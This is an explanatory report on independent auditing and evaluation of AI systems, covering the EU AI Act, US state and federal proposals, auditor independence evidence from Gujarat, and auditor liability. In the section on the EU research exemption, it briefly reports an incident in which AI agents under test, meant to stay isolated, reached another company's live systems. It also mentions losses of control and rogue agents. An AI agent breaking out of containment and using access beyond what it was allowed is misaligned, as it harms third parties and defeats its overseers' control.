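| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts | The developer |
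| Remote biometric identification and some other biometric systems | The developer, if it fully applies official technical standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI that is a safety component of a medical device, lift or similar product | Usually an outside body, under the existing law for that product |

For a hiring tool, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The Act doesn't require an outside review first. New York City's law is far weaker in other respects, but it requires an outsider to calculate the impact ratios.

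The AI Act relies on self-assessment because, according to its preamble, independent certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks these systems pose. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other systems in the first row without a new law. Until it does, the CE mark on a hiring tool doesn't show that anyone independent has tested it.

Under the AI Act's own procedure, an outside assessor called a notified body can see the company's documents and training data, and the model itself if other evidence is not enough. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

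None of this applies yet. The rules for the first two rows of the table were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. The delay gives certifiers time to prepare, but for now it leaves people rejected by a high-risk system with little protection from this part of the Act.

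### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has different rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't require the developer to hire an outside evaluator.

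The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

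These evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, while the Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its framework. A developer active in both places could fail one check and pass the other.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from that market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into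 compliance.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal tests?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. People disagree about whether this puts incidents like the Hugging Face breach outside the Commission's authority.

The case for exemption is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased research model, because the company was measuring the model's abilities, which most people would call testing. A broad exemption also makes sense because developers should look for dangerous abilities before release, and they may look less hard if every test exposes them to a fine.

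There are also arguments that the law applies to the breach. Developers of the riskiest models must deal with systemic risks that arise from "development" as well as from release and use, and including development would have little effect if the law ignored everything before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach, was already public. The exemption also excludes "testing in real-world conditions", and the agents reached another company's live systems.

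That last argument is weaker than it looks. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, but OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated. The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger because the exemption ends when a model is released, but only about 5 per cent of the agents ran on that model. A developer that keeps its most dangerous models for internal use could therefore face fewer duties than one that sells them, and the EU may have to amend the Act to change this.

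### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also sorts systems by risk. According to Cooley, high-risk systems must go through conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Requirements for lower-risk systems include transparency and incident reporting.

Auditing a system again after it changes keeps the findings more current than auditing it yearly, but a developer may call its changes minor to avoid the cost.

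### Proposals in Congress and California

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organisations, receive their results and refer problems to the Attorney General.

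The draft goes further than Illinois because the outside organisation would assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer complied with the law. In the earlier example, the organisation could object that one safeguard was not enough.

The table compares the draft with the outside checks already in law or in the EU code.

| | Illinois | EU high-risk systems that need an outside body | EU general-purpose models under the code | Great American AI Act (draft) |
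|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with Section 10 | Mainly quality management and technical documents | The model's risks and safeguards | Compliance and the adequacy of safety measures |
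| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Before sale and after substantial changes | Usually before release | Twice a year |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | Documents and data; the model if needed | Enough to evaluate the model properly | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No full report | Summaries where needed | Regulator's summary of combined findings |
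| Sanction | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No lawful sale; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the AI Act | Referral to the Attorney General |

By early December nobody had formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

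In 2024 Anthropic wanted outside testing to develop gradually, through trials by companies, governments and academics. By June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory third-party tests of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This is stricter than the Illinois and California laws, under which an auditor's finding doesn't give the government that power.

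Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that added audits to SB 53, introduced the Assure Act in California on 7 December 2026. It would amend SB 53 to place "embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company couldn't choose lenient ones. This partly addresses Lilian Edwards's warning about "cultural capture", but evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may still come to share the staff's views.

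The bill would define a developer as "large" if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, which would cover well-funded start-ups that Illinois's law misses. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill but expects technical fixes, the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally, as well as before release. They would have 24 hours to report a serious incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The definition of a serious incident would include recent losses of control.

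Under one California bill, the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend the training, use or release of a model. This would give the evaluators' findings much more force than a published report, if officials were willing to act on them. Another bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among research, safety work and customers. The state's attorney general sponsors both bills, but neither has passed a committee yet.

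### Can the federal government override state audits?

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, but it has not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force must base its challenges on a statute or the Constitution.

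According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would probably block Illinois's audit requirement, although developers would have federal audits twice a year instead. New York City's law on hiring tools would probably stay in force because it regulates how employers use software.

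Supporters of preemption argue that frontier models are national products and that one state shouldn't set the rules for everyone. A developer can't sensibly maintain a separate safety framework for each of fifty states. The differences between state laws are also growing. If the Assure Act passes, a company could count as a large developer in California but not in Illinois.

Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has had years to act. The burden of complying with several laws looks small so far. Latham & Watkins expects that, apart from the audit, Illinois's law will require only modest changes to companies' existing compliance programmes. ARI objects in particular to making SB 53 the national standard. A federal law modelled on SB 53 that overrode state laws would remove Illinois's audit requirement, the only one any state has passed.

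Illinois has tried to avoid the conflict. Under Section 17, a developer can comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so the voluntary review of new models that Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 would not be enough.

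Without a federal statute, opponents can argue that Illinois is regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all of its pork came from other states. The Court let the ban stand and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere. A challenger would probably have to show that Illinois's law favours local companies, which it doesn't appear to, or that its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its benefits.

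### Compelled speech

The other constitutional objection is that the government normally can't force anyone to speak. Courts are more lenient when a business has to disclose facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not too burdensome. A law requiring reports about catastrophic risk is therefore easier to defend if courts treat those reports as disclosures of fact rather than forced opinions.

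Developers could rely on two 2024 rulings from the federal appeals court for the western states. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably couldn't make online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that requiring platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech was probably unconstitutional too. A frontier developer could argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least as controversial as those subjects, and that Illinois makes it publish an auditor's criticism on its own website.

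The states have a good reply. The California laws concerned what people may say or see online, and the court worried that the state was using the reports to influence that speech. A safety framework mostly concerns hazards and a company's precautions, much like a report on a chemical plant. Illinois also lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Listed companies already have to publish auditors' reports on their accounts, even when they dislike the conclusions.

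The reply is weaker when the hazard is text. If a framework covers a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon, a developer could call the framework a policy about speech. The developer would have a stronger objection to being forced to predict the future than to a report on whether it ran the tests it promised. The Illinois audit consists mainly of such factual checks, so it may be easier to defend than some of the disclosures it examines.

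No court appears to have ruled on a requirement that frontier developers be audited. The closest current case is xAI's challenge to California's law on training data, in which xAI claims, among other things, that the law compels speech. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law, which is encouraging for the states, but the order was preliminary and concerned a disclosure simpler than an audit. Rulings from the western states also don't bind the federal courts in Illinois.

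OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so a lawsuit is more likely to come from another developer, a trade group or the federal government. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, Illinois could require auditors to report privately to the state. That might not end the dispute, because the reports in *NetChoice* also went to the attorney general on request, not to the public.

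## Who may act as an auditor, and what legal effect does a report have?

An auditor chosen and paid by the organization it audits has a reason to be lenient, because that organization also decides who gets the next contract. The auditor can become lenient just by noticing which audit firms keep their clients, without either side proposing anything dishonest.

Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this from other industries. Car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and stations that also sell other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Replacing the auditor regularly has had mixed results, since a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but has to learn the client's systems.

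An auditor's reputation gives it a reason to be honest, but the fear of losing a client can outweigh that reason. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* illustrates the role of reputation with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The case illustrates the limits of reputation at least as well, because Andersen had an excellent name to lose but also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client.

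### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But the price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

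*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with the regulator's help. The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
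| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

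Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The new system cut false passes by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants also polluted less under the new system, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The drop in average emissions also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings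 reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But they expected the parts to work poorly alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the measurements, and re-checks would do little if lenient auditors kept winning contracts.

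### What would work for AI

The central fund is the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors from the total. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In 2022, Raji and colleagues recommended a central fund or a regulator that chooses the auditor.

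Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they offered more work than the researchers needed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to certify AI systems. A random choice among three candidates could easily produce an auditor who knows cybersecurity but not biology. Audits of hiring tools would be a better place to start, since many firms can calculate an impact ratio.

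Whether re-checks would work depends on what the auditor measured. Gujarat has fixed limits, such as 30 milligrams per litre for one measure of water pollution, and a second engineer could repeat the reading ten days later. A second auditor could just as easily recalculate an impact ratio from the same records. But if two auditors disagree about whether a company's safety team has real authority, no measurement can settle the disagreement, so a bonus for accuracy might reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

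Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, so plants had a reason to care whether reports were truthful. An auditor's finding does not give Illinois similar power to shut down an AI model.

### California's register and Virginia's study

California's AB 1405 looks more like Gujarat's old rules than Gujarat's new ones, because the audited party still chooses and pays the auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering.

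A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition describes the ban as applying to any AI audit, which is too broad. A journalist who tests a chatbot from outside isn't examining the company's internal controls, so shouldn't need to register. California doesn't yet require AI audits, so for now the ban would mainly affect companies that volunteer for a compliance check.

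Registration doesn't involve an exam. An auditor pays a fee, lists any certificates it holds and describes its methods, and the register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it. The independence rules are more demanding:

- The auditor can't have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
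- It can't audit its own work.
- It can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the auditee in the past 12 months.
- Nobody working on the audit can seek or accept a job with the auditee until their part in it is over.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier draft that also barred auditors from working for the auditee for a year after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes to work for the auditee has a reason to be lenient. Unlike Gujarat, California doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

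Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of those in AB 1405. Other auditors must state in the report what they didn't assess and where they lacked evidence or access, which would help readers spot a narrow audit. But the auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

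California's SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which companies can choose to hire. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating them by January 2028. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

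As of July 2026, the bill still called for a state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

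Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study. According to the Transparency Coalition, a legislative commission must recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027. If Virginia tests applicants' competence, it will go further than California's register.

### Are there enough auditors to require audits?

Trade groups have argued against requiring audits, citing a lack of standards and qualified auditors. One of them, the Business Software Alliance, told California's Senate in 2025 that it preferred impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves. TechNet, another trade group, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO. It later warned that companies could face several incompatible sets of "best practices" because Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own schemes.

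Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported AB 1405, replied that demand would draw people into the new market to fill the gap, and that a state register would help companies find auditors. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want the government to require audits by professionals who follow set standards under official oversight, as in finance. They expect a "virtuous cycle" in which the public comes to value audits as the requirements expand.

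The industry groups also opposed AB 1405, which supplies some of the missing rules. If a law requires audits only from a later date, as Illinois's does, the requirement could take effect before standards are ready. Auditors might then accept the company's own definitions, as EY did when it audited Facebook.

### Who controls the equipment?

Auditors can be qualified and honest but still depend on someone else's computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a framework for judging this dependence. It separates the power to decide what to test and how ("design authority") from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs ("infrastructure authority").

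Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects. Only two reached high independence, and African researchers controlled both the design and the infrastructure in those two. One was a Ugandan speech-recognition project that paid for its computing with a grant. Projects in which African researchers controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. Masakhane, an African research community, reached that level with a benchmark it designed itself but tested with free credits from OpenAI.

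This evidence is weaker than it seems because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The link with infrastructure is therefore partly true by definition, as they acknowledge. Twelve projects are also too few to establish a general rule.

The same division of work appeared in three joint exercises run by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published reports don't show it running a model. They don't show Canada's institute running one in any of the exercises either, so a lack of national wealth can't be the whole explanation. In the agent test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the Kiswahili errors, but they didn't control the scoring tools.

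AB 1405's specific bans concern money, jobs and reviewing one's own work. An auditor could comply with all of them and still depend on the auditee for free access to its models, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI. SB 813 goes a little further by requiring the state to consider whether an IVO has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. The state could decide that this includes computing credits.

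### What a report can do in law

The table shows four legal effects that a report can have, depending on the law that applies.

| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger enforcement | An auditor finds that a developer broke its own safety framework, and the attorney general sues |
| Serve as evidence | A rejected applicant cites a published impact ratio of 0.60 in a discrimination case |
| Support a defence of reasonable care | A developer shows that it hired a competent auditor and fixed the faults the auditor found |
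| Shield the auditee | A court dismisses an injury claim because the product had a certificate |

A company is usually liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. Passing an audit helps to show reasonable care but doesn't prove it, because the audit's standard may be too low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

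A report can also be used against the company that commissioned it. If the company ignored an auditor's warning about a fault that later injured someone, the report is strong evidence that the company knew about the fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee counts this evidence among the benefits of audits.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began as a proposal to protect developers of certified AI products from many lawsuits. If a certified delivery robot injured a pedestrian who then sued the developer, the pedestrian's chances of winning would depend on which version of the bill applied.

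| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit | What the pedestrian would need |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | A complete defence | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | The court presumes that the developer took due care | Evidence that it did not |
| Law enacted in September 2026 | An audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive | The usual proof of negligence |

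Developers need some reward for joining a voluntary scheme, and protection from lawsuits is a valuable one. Academics and civil society experts who supported the draft argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could update the safety standards, and developers would have a reason to meet them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought public trust might be enough reward for certification, without a legal defence. It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving vehicles but puts them on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the defence would prevent the family from recovering damages from the company or the developer. The defence would also have discouraged companies from looking for dangers, since they could lose it only through intentional misconduct. The committee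 also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, made the best argument against the liability shield when they pointed out that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards. A careful developer can use a sound audit in its defence, and the injured person can still show that the audit was poor or missed the relevant fault.

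But the enacted version may attract few volunteers because it offers companies little they didn't already have. The state must also identify the standards before it is clear which audits the evidence clause will cover.

### When a company can keep findings out of court

A company that fears bad results may ask its lawyers to commission the tests. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule partly protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires an expert to test a hiring program and help assess the employer's legal risk, a rejected applicant may never see the expert's report.

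Hiring an auditor through a lawyer doesn't by itself protect the report from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

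Independent auditors have an even weaker claim to secrecy. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to protect an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities. It called the auditor a "public watchdog" who must stay independent of the client and owes ultimate allegiance to its creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. A court could reason the same way about an AI auditor who certifies a product to the public.

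Privilege also protects communications, not the underlying facts. The rejected applicant could still ask the court to order the employer to produce its hiring records, and her own expert could calculate the impact ratio from them. A company can legitimately have its lawyers run a private test, then fix the faults before the official audit. The public benefits if the company does fix them, but the official report may never mention them. AB 1405 and SB 813 don't create a special privilege for AI audits.

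### Can people who relied on an audit sue the auditor?

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved its quality system, which allowed the implants to carry the CE mark. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and had never inspected the business records or the implants. Schmitt argued that inspecting the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

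In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that medical device certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine business records or test devices, but had to investigate if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The Court left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

National courts reached different results. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017 because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a negligent certifier can be liable to patients, and sent another implant case back to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in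 2021. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered the company to provisionally pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each, roughly €60 million in total.

American courts have been reluctant to make accountants pay everyone who loses money after reading an audit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's Supreme Court largely followed this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), which normally allows only the client to sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Outsiders can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor intended to influence them or a small group they belong to, and auditors who lie face wider liability.

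Someone who is physically injured by a product may be able to sue the organization that endorsed it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher because it had used the seal to encourage people to buy products it claimed to have examined.

Courts haven't settled which of these approaches applies to AI auditors. An employer that buys a hiring program because of a favourable audit has a claim much like an investor's, so in California it might have to show that the auditor expected such customers to rely on the report. Someone injured by a certified medical chatbot has a claim more like that of the woman in the shoes. But a company attacked by a rogue AI agent may never have heard of the audit, in which case it can hardly claim to have relied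 on it. The German approach is more useful to such a victim, because courts ask whether the certification rules exist to protect people like the claimant, not whether the claimant read the certificate.

A court would also have to decide what a careful auditor should have done. Accountants have detailed professional standards for this, but AI auditors have few. AB 1405 requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor who accepted the company's assurances could argue that the contract did not allow it to check them, and a victim could reply that the auditor should then have refused to give a favourable opinion.

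Neither California law specifies when people other than the client can sue an auditor. The EU's AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but does not specify whom they must compensate. An auditor can limit its client's claims by contract, but that limit may not bind anyone else. If courts make AI auditors pay for every harm they fail to foresee, some of the few qualified organisations may stop offering audits. But if only the client can sue, auditors will have little to fear from approving a dangerous system that the client wants to sell. Legislators could avoid both results by capping damages for honest mistakes but not for knowingly signing a false report.
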